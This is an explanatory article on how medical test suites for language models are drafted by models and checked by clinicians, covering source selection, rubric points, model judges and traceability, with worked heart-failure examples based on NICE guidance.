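# Medical test suites for language models, drafted by a model and checked by clinicians

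## Why let a language model draft medical test questions for clinicians to check?

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test questions and a marking method for measuring what a language model can do. Medicine has dozens of them, which developers use to compare models. Health systems sometimes treat the scores as a sign that a model is ready for clinical work. For many recent suites, a language model drafted the questions and answers, and clinicians then accepted, corrected or rejected them.

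### What an item contains

An item is one entry in a suite, made up of a question and everything needed to mark an answer to it. For a multiple-choice question, that means the options and a note of which one is right, while a free-text question needs more.

For *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected questions that patients had asked an online health service and had physicians answer 201 of them. One question is about treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes. The physician's reply recommends either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of blood-pressure drug), alone or with other drugs such as thiazides. This reply is the reference answer, the answer stored with the item as correct. Physicians then broke it into statements that a marker can check one at a time. The statement that treatment should include an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both, is a "Must Have".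 Two others, about which drugs can be combined with each class, are only "Nice to Have". Statements like these are rubric points, which are requirements or prohibitions that are marked separately and usually weighted.

The tested model is the one whose answers the suite scores. It receives only the question. Manes and colleagues compute its comprehensiveness as the fraction of the item's Must Have statements that its answer supports. They also count the statements that the answer contradicts. If a tested model recommends an ACE inhibitor with a thiazide, it meets the one Must Have and scores 1. If it tells the patient to take an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together, it scores 0 and has one contradiction.

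A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing the chosen letter with the stored one. For free text, the grader is usually a model judge, a second language model that checks the answer against the reference answer or the rubric points.

### Three ways of obtaining items

The cheapest way to build a medical test suite is to borrow questions from examinations for doctors. MedQA-USMLE uses questions from the United States licensing examination, and MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each question comes with an official answer, so marking costs almost nothing.

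Models now do very well on many medical exam questions, though not on all of them. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models in September 2026, and the best scored 94.7% on MedQA-USMLE, against 87% for human experts. The confidence intervals of the four leading models overlapped on all four question sets in the study, so their scores could not rank them. The licensing exam, the best-known test in the field, therefore no longer separates the leading models. Other question sets are still difficult. The best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, below the expert figure of 90%, and *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models it tested averaged under 25% on MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice set.

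A high exam score is also hard to interpret. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The questions may account for some of that fall, since a question written around four options can have several defensible answers without them, but real patients do not come with answer options. The models may also have memorized the questions, which have been on the public web for years. Shown only the options, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. Memorization does not seem to be the main reason for the scores, though, because for every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

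The second way is to have clinicians write the items. *K-QA* had physicians write its reference answers, with instructions not to use generative models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese suite of 2,500 cases, involved 141 physicians, and a physician other than its author reviewed each case. HealthBench, OpenAI's suite of health conversations, relies on rubrics written by physicians. Clinicians can write about situations they meet in practice and decide which omissions would be dangerous.

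Clinicians cannot easily write thousands of items and then keep them up to date. The 201 answers in *K-QA* took roughly 400 hours. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, point out that a single reference answer may require a physician to read through a patient's chart and make a judgement, which is why sets labelled entirely by physicians tend to be small. A small set gives wide margins of error and leaves most conditions and kinds of patient untested.

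The third way is to have a model draft each item from a source passage and clinicians check it. The source can be almost any medical text. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to turn textbook paragraphs into 5,543 items. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with hospital discharge summaries, and *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from newly published case reports.

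Time is the obvious attraction. In a side experiment by Wang and colleagues, physicians needed 188.9 hours to write questions for 100 case reports, while a pair of model agents, one drafting and one criticising, needed less than an hour of computing. Reviewing physicians passed about the same share of each, 92.5% and 93.0%. (The hour leaves out the physicians' reviewing time, which is where most of the human effort now goes.)

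Medicine also changes over time and differs from country to country. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to draft a test suite for the UK Health Security Agency from current government guidance. They automated the drafting because writing thousands of questions by hand would take many hours, officials revise the guidance often, and the same pipeline can later take in other collections of documents. They added that newly written questions cannot have been in any model's training data, although the guidance itself probably was. That advantage weakens once the questions are public, because later models may be trained on them.

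There is some evidence that models score higher on older cases. In a pilot for *LiveClin*, GPT-5 answered every question correctly in as many as 45.0% of cases published before its knowledge cutoff, and in nearly ten percentage points fewer of those published after it. The model may have already seen the older reports, or it may have lacked the newer medical knowledge. The gap doesn't show which, but either way, scores become inflated as a suite ages. Wang and colleagues therefore plan to replace the whole set every January and July, which would be hard to do if physicians wrote each question from scratch.

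Test questions about local practice need the same upkeep. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used a drafting model to compare the American and international editions of a clinical reference work, *BMJ Best Practice*, and write 731 scenarios on points where the two differ. Another 630 scenarios concern recommendations that had recently changed. *AusClinBench* (2026) covers current Australian clinical policy with only 142 items, but each one includes the address of its source, the date of access, the sentence supporting the answer and the date from which the rule applies. A program fetches each source again to confirm that the sentence is still there.

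### Who does what, and the circle this creates

Usually, a language model writes the questions and clinicians can reject them. The test's builders choose the source documents and cut them into passages. The model then drafts a question, a reference answer and either wrong options or rubric points. Software, often another language model, removes drafts with visible faults. Clinicians then check some or all of the remaining drafts against the source.

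Clinicians often work at the start of the process too. Kim and colleagues had three physicians and a nurse design 80 templates for questions that staff ask when they read a patient's file, and the model used these as examples. The second and third ways are also not always clearly distinct. In *K-QA*, physicians wrote the answers by hand, then GPT-4 proposed how to split them into statements and the physicians amended its proposals.

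Ye and colleagues describe a circularity in which AI systems help to build the tests used to judge AI systems. For *LiveClin*, OpenAI's o3 drafted the questions, criticised them, screened them before the physicians saw them and translated them into Chinese for the physicians to read. It then sat the test and finished among the top models, though its rank alone doesn't prove that the test favoured it, since a strong model would also do well on a fair test. Bergamaschi and colleagues used one Gemini model to write their core scenarios and another to mark the answers, and the tested models were also Gemini models. This overlap matters more in their comparison of doctors working with and without Gemini's recommendations, where a Gemini model marked both sets of plans, than in comparisons between Gemini setups.

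Some builders don't use the same model to mark answers and take the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal chose a model judge from outside the fourteen models they tested, and Kim and colleagues dropped GPT-5.4 from their free-text comparison because it was marking the answers.

Two safeguards limit the circularity of testing language models with questions that a model drafted. The source passage comes from outside the model, so anyone who has it can show where a draft gets it wrong. The clinician can also reject a draft that matches the passage but makes no medical sense. Both safeguards can fail. Ye and colleagues judged at least 27% of the test answers in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used suite of clinical score calculations, likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. GPT-4 had helped to produce those reference answers. How far such a suite can be trusted therefore depends heavily on how much checking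 the clinicians actually did.

### What "clinician-verified" can mean

In the fullest form of checking, a clinician reviews every item. Kim and colleagues had eleven physicians and a nurse review all of the drafts over three weeks. The finished suite has 16,072 question-and-answer pairs, or more than 1,300 per reviewer. Only one reviewer saw each patient's set, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. Other builders add a second reader. Wang and colleagues had senior physicians inspect the first reviewers' work, and Colelough and colleagues obtained a second, blinded annotation for about 45% of their items. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a suite of ethical dilemmas in medicine, required a second physician to approve every case. The physicians had time to review only 110 drafts and rejected 60, which left a suite of 50.

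In a weaker sense, "checked by clinicians" means that they reviewed a sample of the questions. Experts working with Harris and colleagues reviewed 800 of 8,090 questions and estimated that 5.5% of the whole suite was ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). Reporting this estimate is useful and honest about the remaining faults, but the review fixes nothing outside the sample. If the estimate is right, about 400 of the 7,290 questions that no expert read are defective.

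Small samples leave more room for doubt. Three resident physicians audited 100 of the 1,500 items in *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a suite built on the records of obstetric and gynaecological patients. They classed 96 reference answers as correct, one as incorrect and three as uncertain, from which the paper infers that fewer than 5% of all the answers are clearly wrong. One error in 100 just about supports that figure, but if the three uncertain answers are also counted as errors, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval rises to nearly 10%.

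In the third sense, clinicians see only the items on which models disagree. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The models agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different verdicts on the remaining 11. Only those 11 went to clinicians for a direct decision. A board of clinicians also reviewed a subset of cases without seeing the models' verdicts, so the suite mixes the second and third senses. The paper uses "clinician-validated" to describe the 25 scenarios behind the cases, which clinicians wrote and validated along with their decision rules. The reference verdicts for most individual patients came from a vote among models.

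Sending clinicians only the questions on which the models disagree is a sensible use of their limited time if models that agree are usually right. But errors that all the models share will never reach the clinicians. Ye and colleagues followed a similar logic in their audit, where physicians recalculated 50 answers drawn from those on which the original and a newly computed answer differed most. This kind of selection is good for finding faults, but it cannot show how common they are in the whole suite, because the reviewers looked where faults were most likely.

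A suite can be good or bad under any of the three senses. Its quality depends first on how often the drafts are wrong, and then on whether clinicians notice the errors when a fluent answer is already on the screen. It also depends on traceability, meaning that a reader can follow each question, answer and rubric point back to a dated source passage and to whoever wrote and approved it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that states a medical claim to the supporting span of text, but a clinician's signature alone does not provide such a link. If the drafting model or a closely related one is also being tested, the suite's quality also depends on whether the drafting gives that model an advantage.

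## How does a model turn a source passage into a question and answer?

A drafting model works from the text in its prompt, so the builders' choice of documents, editions and passages determines much of what the questions and answers contain.

*RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) quotes a recommendation from NICE, the UK's national body for clinical guidelines. It says that doctors treating heart failure with reduced ejection fraction should offer both an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker licensed for heart failure, and use clinical judgement to decide which drug to start first. In this form of heart failure, the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat. The recommendation ends with a date mark, 2010.

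### Choosing and dating the documents

According to NICE's *Update information* (2018), a plain 2010 date mark means that NICE reviewed the evidence in that year. But the recommendation's wording is more recent, because NICE only adopted the phrase "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" throughout the guideline in its 2018 edition. An item based on this recommendation therefore needs two dates, one for the evidence and one for the edition.

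The advice has also changed. NICE's *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018, last updated 3 September 2025) now tells doctors to offer four drugs: the original two, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist (MRA) and an SGLT2 inhibitor. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that adding an SGLT2 inhibitor to the other drugs reduced deaths and hospital admissions without an important increase in side effects. A question drafted from the older text would still read well, but its reference answer would omit the MRA and the SGLT2 inhibitor.

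Kell and colleagues had generated their questions by October 2023, when the two-drug advice still stood. For *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to draft questions from ten guidelines, and they cite the 2018 edition for heart failure. Some of their references were accessed on 23 August 2025, eleven days before the update, so any question on the old drug combination would have been out of date almost at once.

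Changes like this are common. The Google Research pipeline of Bergamaschi and colleagues drafts items from *BMJ Best Practice* monographs, which are long reference articles on single conditions. They compared copies of the US editions from December 2025 and September 2026 and found revisions to 283 topics. A Gemini model classified 140 of these topics, about 40% of the 354 US monographs, as having changes that would alter a clinical decision. Saving a dated copy of the whole source, as they did, at least lets a builder find out later which items to replace.

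### Cutting the text into passages

The simplest way to cut a document is to follow its own units. Kell and colleagues drafted from one recommendation at a time, and Colelough and colleagues, at the US National Library of Medicine, drafted from textbook paragraphs. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source program that drafts test questions from any set of documents, looks for changes of subject instead. It turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For two neighbouring sentences with embeddings e₁ and e₂, it then computes

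similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

which is close to 1 when the sentences are about the same thing. A passage ends once it has passed a minimum length and either the similarity to the next sentence drops below a threshold or adding that sentence would exceed a maximum length.

A short source passage can leave out exceptions that appear elsewhere in the guideline. In NICE's current heart-failure guideline, the four-drug combination is in recommendation 1.4.1, but the exceptions are in 1.4.3 and 1.4.4. People who cannot tolerate an ACE inhibitor should get a different drug in its place. If the problem was angioedema, a swelling that can block the airway, NICE tells doctors to offer the other three drugs and consider an ARB. If a model receives only 1.4.1 and adds a history of angioedema to make an invented patient more realistic, the suite will store a dangerous answer as the correct one.

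Long passages cause a different problem because they contain dozens of facts. A question meant to cover them all can end up as broad as "How should doctors manage heart failure?", which no short reference answer can settle. Long passages also put rules for many kinds of patient side by side. When Bergamaschi and colleagues tested models on finished scenarios, all seven Gemini models followed the guidance more often with a condensed excerpt in the prompt than with the full monograph, and the best reached 96.2% with the right excerpt. A drafting model may well have the same difficulty with long passages. The comparison favors the excerpts, though, because the pipeline had drafted the scenarios from those same extracted sections.

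There is otherwise little evidence on how passage length affects drafting. *YourBench* reports that slightly fewer questions are valid when the question or answer is very long, but it doesn't compare passages of different lengths. Short passages can produce vague questions too. One question in *RealMedQA* is what to consider when revising the management programme of a child or adolescent, and the stored answer is a single sentence about reducing or stopping two muscle-relaxing drugs.

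A common compromise is to keep the passage short and add context. *YourBench* gives the model a summary of the document, usually three to five sentences long, with each passage. The summary shows what the document is about, but a summary that short is unlikely to mention a detail such as angioedema when the guideline is 39 pages long. *YourBench* also combines random passages from the same document to produce questions that require more than one passage. For a clinical guideline, it would make more sense to combine each recommendation with its exceptions.

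### Discarding passages and choosing a format

Some passages aren't worth a question. Under the *YourBench* prompt, the model must write nothing for a passage that consists only of menus, advertisements or footers, and must give its reason. Ding and colleagues filter by clinical content, using o4-mini to pick the ten most actionable statements in each guideline and leave out research plans and committee details. The same model then scores each statement on five yes-or-no points, such as whether it involves drug treatment or includes a target value. One "yes" is enough to keep a statement. This filter removed only 22 of 522 statements, which is not surprising because o4-mini was checking its own selection.

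The question format depends on how the builders want to mark the answers. Multiple-choice questions need wrong options that are plausible but clearly wrong for the patient described. *HealthBranches* (Cosentino, Defilippo and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a free-text answer, which became the correct option. The model then added four options that would make sense for the condition but did not follow from the patient's path through a textbook decision tree.

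Free-text items need no wrong options, but their reference answers must be complete. Ding and colleagues use each guideline statement, word for word, as the reference answer. The model writes five short patient scenarios for each statement, plus a question that leads to it. This gives the model little chance to misstate the medical content. However, because the model works backwards from a given answer, it can still write a scenario to which other recommendations in the guideline apply equally well.

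### Prompting the model

A drafting prompt usually contains the passage, some context, instructions on style and a fixed output format. In *YourBench*, the model first analyses the passage in writing. For each item, it then returns the question, the answer, the reasoning behind the question, one of ten question types, a difficulty rating from 1 to 10 and exact quotations that support the answer. The prompt forbids phrases such as "according to the document", because the model being tested will not have the document.

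The number of questions requested also matters. Kell and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same instruction sheet as their medical students but asked it for 20 questions per recommendation, while the students wrote up to five. Reviewers rated 52 of 400 model-written questions, and 178 of 800 student-written ones, as both fully realistic and fully answered by the recommendation. The quota may explain part of the gap, since a two-sentence recommendation does not provide enough material for 20 good questions. *YourBench* instead leaves the number of questions to the model, based on what the passage can support, and runs several models on each passage so that the set doesn't reflect only one model's tendencies.

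### Checking drafts and removing duplicates

Because each *YourBench* draft comes with quotations, a program can check whether they are really in the passage. It compares a quotation c with every stretch of text s in the passage and takes the best value of

2 × (number of matching characters) / (length of c + length of s)

An exact quotation scores 1. The program keeps a draft if its quotations score above 0.85 on average, a threshold that allows for small copying errors.

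This check catches invented quotations, but it does not test whether a real quotation supports the answer. In one published example, based on a news story about a man who stopped an armed robbery at a juice shop, the drafted answer was that the community now feels safer. The two quotations given as evidence are genuine remarks by the shop owner, that the man treats the staff like sisters and that the owner will be there for him in return. Neither is about safety, but human raters passed the item as valid.

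Cosentino and colleagues used models' wrong answers to find faulty items. They selected 1,203 questions that two large Llama models and at least five smaller models had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o, with web search, and a human reviewer then decided whether to keep, correct or delete each one. This works well when the stored answer is wrong and most models answer correctly. If the models make the same mistake as the drafting model, the item looks easy and nobody examines it.

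Several models working on overlapping passages will often write the same question. *YourBench* computes an embedding for each question, groups questions with a similarity above 0.9 and keeps one from each group. It then weights that question in the final score in proportion to the size of its group. This weighting is questionable for a medical suite, because a fact that many models write questions about may be prominent in the text without being important for patients.

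For *YourBench*, 20 trained annotators rated 2,000 of the remaining questions, with three annotators for each question. The source documents all dated from after 1 March 2025 and included news, government, legal, sports and medical texts. A question counted as valid if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and summary alone. On average across drafting models from 2024 and early 2025, about 85% of questions were valid. The share was 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini, which wrote the least varied questions, and 81% for Qwen2.5 32B, which wrote the most varied.

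The annotators behind the 85% figure judged whether a question made sense and whether the text could answer it, not whether the stored answer was medically sound. *YourBench* also used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to imitate seven parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. These parts included anatomy, virology and nutrition. When scores were averaged over the seven subjects, eight models ranked in the same order as on the original test. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. The eight models differed greatly in ability, so their ranking could stay the same even if many of the new questions were poor.

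### Drafting from trees and graphs

A model can keep exceptions attached to their rules by turning the source into a structured record before drafting anything. Bergamaschi and colleagues do this with all 436 of their monographs. Gemini 3 Flash extracts lists of possible diagnoses, tests and complications from each one, along with a treatment tree. Each node of the tree describes a group of patients and the treatments recommended for them. Alternative drugs share one entry, drugs to take together get separate entries, and a treatment to try only after another has failed goes on a branch below that one. In such a tree, patients with angioedema would have their own branch.

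The pipeline checks these records before it uses them. Fixed rules detect loops, empty fields and branches that end without a treatment. Gemini then compares the record with the monograph in two separate reviews and flags any drug, dose or test that is not in the monograph, even if it is medically correct. The model repairs the flagged parts, and the pipeline repeats the checks.

Gemini 3 Flash writes two to four patient scenarios, including typical, unusual and borderline cases, from each path through a tree or each entry in a list. The prompt requires findings that rule out the neighbouring branches, so that only one path fits the patient. Each scenario comes with a reference plan. Rules remove guideline names, and a model compares the scenario first with the extracted record and then with the original monograph. If the scenario fails either check, the pipeline rewrites it, up to five times.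 This produced 32,621 scenarios. Bergamaschi and colleagues drew 3,200 of them, with 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

Gemini models do almost all of this checking, and they also take the test and grade it. No specialist clinician audited the scenarios one by one. A review of some results found occasional confusion about the care setting, such as emergency treatment or a hospital ward, and a few errors in the extracted trees.

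Nine primary care physicians helped validate the model judge, which rates each plan on a four-point scale from "adherent" to "major deviation". They rated AI-written plans for 200 scenarios, and the judge gave the same rating in 89.0% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the physicians saw an early version of the judge's rating and could simply confirm it, and the developers tuned the judge on the same 200 plans. The physicians also rated 158 of the plans "adherent", so a judge that always gave that rating would have matched them 79% of the time. Of the 42 plans in which they found a deviation, the judge rated 13 "adherent". Only one plan had a major deviation, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well the judge detects dangerous advice.

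Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, did not use a language model for any of the drafting. Their source was the World Health Organization's 80-page handbook on childhood illness, which consists of flowcharts and checklists. They first tried to extract its rules with PDF software and language models, but these missed conditions that the flowcharts show through colour and nested branches. A physician with long experience of using the handbook in sub-Saharan Africa therefore recorded the rules by hand. Cosentino and colleagues did have a model read decision trees from textbooks, and then had to look for flawed questions.

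The result is a graph, a network of nodes joined by labelled links called edges. It has 31 conditions, 79 symptoms, 84 treatments, 15 follow-up schedules and four levels of severity. For example, an edge connects a condition to each of its treatments. To make a question, a program picks an edge, inserts the condition and a suitable age into one of four sentence templates, and uses the node at the other end as the correct answer. It then draws three wrong options at random from nodes of the same type that fit the child's age. The suite has 432 such questions, and the program can produce new versions with other ages, wordings and options.

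This method covers every relationship in the graph and cannot invent a treatment, but it can still produce a bad question. In one published example, a 21-month-old child has convulsions and the correct answer is "Very Severe Disease", but one of the supposedly wrong options is "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease", which includes the correct answer. Any mistaken edge in the graph would also carry over into every question that uses it. The physician who built the graph was the only person to review the questions, so a misreading of the handbook could easily have gone unnoticed.

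### From recommendation to finished item

The table shows three drafts that a model might write from the two-drug heart-failure recommendation. All three are constructed for illustration.

| Draft | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A 67-year-old woman has newly diagnosed heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. She takes no medicines and has no reason to avoid any heart drug. Under the NICE guideline in force in October 2023, which two classes of drug should her doctor offer first, and in what order? | An ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker licensed for heart failure. The guideline sets no order, so the doctor should use clinical judgement about which to start first. |
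| Bad: too vague | What is the treatment for heart failure? | An ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. |
| Bad: invented detail | A 67-year-old woman has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. Which drug should she start first? | The ACE inhibitor. Her doctor should add a beta-blocker after two weeks. |

The good draft keeps the condition that limits the recommendation, rules out the main exceptions and includes the date. Everything in its answer comes from the source. The answer would still have to be split into rubric points before it could be used to mark free-text replies.

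The vague draft omits "reduced ejection fraction". NICE has separate recommendations for people whose ejection fraction is normal or only slightly low, so the stored answer is wrong for many patients with heart failure. Automatic checks could easily miss this, because the passage contains the answer and the quotation would match. People miss it too. A primary care physician approved the question "What treatment should I use for heart failure?" for this recommendation, and Kell and colleagues then gave it to their question writers as an example. The omission would matter more for marking a model's advice than it did for them, because they were testing whether a search system finds the right recommendation.

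In the third draft, the model made up an order and an interval. To support its answer, it could quote the sentence about using clinical judgement to decide which drug comes first. That quotation would score 1 on the *YourBench* check because it is exact, even though it contradicts the answer. A second model that compared the whole answer with the source, as in the BMJ-based pipeline, would be more likely to catch the error.

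Even the good draft is now out of date. The stored answer names two drugs, but since September 2025 a tested model that gives current advice will name four. Adding the missing drugs would not fully update the item, because the new recommendation no longer covers which drug to start first. Recommendations 1.7.1 and 1.7.2, several pages later, cover how to introduce the medicines, so the drafting model would need a different passage to write the second half of the answer.

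## How is each rubric point traced to its source?

The reference answer in the good heart-failure draft contains three claims: offer an ACE inhibitor, offer a beta-blocker licensed for heart failure, and let clinical judgement decide which comes first. A tested model could name both drugs correctly and then invent an order. If markers can only call that reply right or wrong, the score won't reflect both the correct drugs and the invented order, and two markers may well disagree. Separate rubric points avoid this because the marker decides only whether the reply meets each one.

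### From points to a score

HealthBench uses this method on a large scale. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric points for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 points per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. Each point has a value between −10 and +10, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. A model judge decides which points the answer meets, and then

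score = (sum of the values of all points met) / (sum of the positive values)

If the result is below 0, the score is 0.

In one HealthBench conversation, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who has a large joint bleed. The patient has received clotting factor, but the blood pressure is still dropping. Ravichandran and colleagues list four rubric points:

- tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences (+10)
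- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

Their own company's assistant mentioned fluids but did not tell the user to call for help or give a dose. On these four points it earns (7 − 10) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3/25, so its score is 0. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The difference is this large because two points cover the same omission, so the reply misses out on 10 and loses another 10. The physicians may have wanted that in an emergency, but neither point alone shows that the call for help is worth 20.

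### Do explicit points help a model judge?

The best evidence here that rubric points are traced to a source comes from *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 400 long medical conversations. Model agents drafted the conversations, and staff with medical training edited them. The last message in each conversation tests whether the model remembers earlier details or follows its instructions, and it comes with one or more "test points". In one example, a user asks about a "gentle collagen booster". To meet the test point, the model must understand that this means bakuchiol, a product mentioned earlier in the conversation, and not a copper peptide serum.

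Yang and colleagues tried six models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The judges agreed with human markers on 38% to 41% of answers without the test points, and on 85% (GPT-5) to 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with them.

Agreement of 40% is low for a yes-or-no decision. The human markers passed about 47% of the answers from seven leading models, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often. The judges were probably marking something else, perhaps whether the reply sounded like reasonable medical advice. If the human markers worked from the same test points, some of the improvement may come from giving the judges the markers' own key. Most of these points also concern memory and instructions, which are easier to define than whether a treatment plan is adequate.

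### What a full trace records

A HealthBench rubric point has a value and a label for one of five qualities, such as accuracy or completeness. Neither shows where the requirement came from. A full trace would add the source passage, its edition and date, the drafter, the reviewer, the changes made and the reason for the value.

The trace should contain the words of the source passage as well as its number, because the numbering can change between editions. In the 2018 edition of NICE's heart-failure guideline (*Recommendations*), 1.4.4 covers blood tests before and after starting an ACE inhibitor. In the current edition, 1.4.4 is about patients who cannot tolerate certain medicines. A trace to the 2018 passage that read only "NICE, 1.4.4" would now lead to the wrong advice.

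A builder also needs the date the text was copied, because an edition can change after it is published. NICE published the current edition in September 2025, then amended its explanatory text in October, to make clear that patients need an ECG before starting a beta-blocker, and again in December. Wording can also change before publication. The medical magazine Pulse reported that the final 2025 guidance dropped an earlier recommendation that GPs start SGLT2 inhibitors only on a specialist's advice. A GP who followed the final version would lose marks on a rubric point based on the earlier text.

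Shortened versions of a guideline cause similar trouble. NICE's *Chronic heart failure* (2018), a one-page summary of the older edition, lists the ACE inhibitor and the beta-blocker but leaves out the sentence about clinical judgement. Anyone who checked the example's third claim against the summary would find no support for it.

The drafter's entry should name the person or model that wrote the point and, for a model, include the version and prompt. If a builder later finds that one model tends to invent dosing intervals, they can use this entry to find other points to check. The reviewer's entry should give a name or role and a date. The record of changes should keep the original wording beside the final wording, because a signature alone doesn't show whether the reviewer rewrote the point or quickly accepted it.

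The reason for the weight is the easiest entry to forget. Guidelines don't assign points, so somebody has to decide that an ACE inhibitor is worth five and a blood test two. The trace has to include that person's reasoning, because no source passage can justify the numbers.

### Two worked designs

The most thorough example is Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language suite of 1,536 items and 6,411 rubric points that *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* introduced in 2026. Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals worked on it in separate roles. Two advisers set the scope and rules, seven specialists wrote the points, three verifiers checked the evidence and two independent reviewers settled disputes.

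The rules require each point to describe one behaviour, either expected or prohibited. A medical claim can count only once within an item, which would rule out HealthBench's pair of points about calling for help. The wording must match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" a disease cannot become "diagnostic of" it. Weights depend on clinical importance and the harm an error could do.

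Each medical claim has an evidence record that gives the issuing organisation, the document's title, year and version, and the exact passage. The record also lists the conditions under which the evidence applies, such as patient group, specimen type, unit of measurement, threshold and region. The evidence comes from a closed collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks.

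A program built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then audits each point against the collection. It labels the point "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch", which means the evidence is real but does not fit the patient in the case. Physicians review the findings, then revise and resubmit the point until every link in the chain is supported. Clinicians therefore write the drafts and a model helps to check them, which reverses the usual division of labour. But the same model later marks the answers, so wording that it misinterprets could get through both stages.

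The evidence record describes the source very well, but its published list of fields doesn't include who drafted the point, what changed between audits or why the point has its weight. Outsiders also cannot yet trace a point to its source themselves, because the paper's data statement covers a leaderboard and a description of the suite, but not the points or their records.

*ClinConsensus* has many more points, exactly 30 per case, but publishes much less about where they come from. In a pilot, shorter lists missed central content and longer ones added minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 points. All points are yes-or-no and count equally, so failing to send a patient to the emergency department lowers the score no more than any other omission. The paper leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

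It does require a minimum number of points. An answer that meets s of the 30 earns

credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21

so nine points earn nothing, ten earn 0.048 and fifteen earn 0.286. The threshold comes from 285 answers written by physicians, which met 10.19 points on average. In other words, the physicians' own answers missed about two-thirds of what the rubrics asked for. Each point may be reasonable by itself, but together they demand far more than a doctor normally writes.

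*ClinConsensus* illustrates traceability with the case of a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who wakes with chest pain and sweating. A table lists what guidelines would expect, such as an ECG and a blood test for heart damage, beside the matching rubric points. However, it paraphrases these expectations without naming a guideline, edition or passage. The builders have internal files on the origin of each case but withhold them, partly to protect the physicians' privacy. If a chest-pain guideline changed, an outside user could not look up which of the 75,000 rubric points it affected.

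### The heart-failure answer as rubric points

The question in the heart-failure item is which two classes of drug a 67-year-old woman should receive first under the guideline in force in October 2023. The table lists the points in the reference answer, plus one penalty. Under the 2018 edition, doctors were to offer an MRA only if symptoms continued on the first two drugs, so a drafting model might reasonably penalise an answer that recommends starting one immediately. The points and weights are invented for illustration.

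| Rubric point | Weight | Passage in the 2018 edition | After the September 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an ACE inhibitor | +5 | 1.4.1, date mark 2010 | Still right, but needs a new citation |
| Recommends a beta-blocker | +5 | 1.4.1, date mark 2010 | Still right, but needs a new citation |
| Leaves the starting order to clinical judgement | +2 | 1.4.1, date mark 2010 | Needs rewriting, because the choice now involves four drugs |
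| Recommends an MRA from the start | −4 | 1.4.15, date mark 2018 | Wrong, because NICE now recommends this |

The full trace for the penalty might look like this, again with invented details for the people and the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source passage | Offer an MRA with the other two drugs "if they continue to have symptoms of heart failure" |
| Edition and date | NICE chronic heart failure guideline, 2018 edition, recommendation 1.4.15, copied 2 October 2023 |
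| Applies to | People with reduced ejection fraction who already take an ACE inhibitor (or ARB) and a beta-blocker |
| Drafter | Drafting model, version and prompt on file, 4 October 2023 |
| Reviewer | Consultant cardiologist, 11 October 2023 |
| Changes made | Replaced "dangerous" with "not yet recommended"; reduced the penalty from −8 to −4 |
| Reason for the weight | An MRA can raise potassium to harmful levels, but blood tests usually catch this in time |

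The rubric stays valid as long as the question keeps its date. If a builder changed the question to ask what the woman's doctor should offer now but left the rubric alone, an outdated reply that names two drugs and leaves the order open would score 12/12 by HealthBench's formula. A current reply that names all four and leaves the order open would score (5 + 5 + 2 − 4) / 12, or 0.67, so the suite would rank the worse advice higher.

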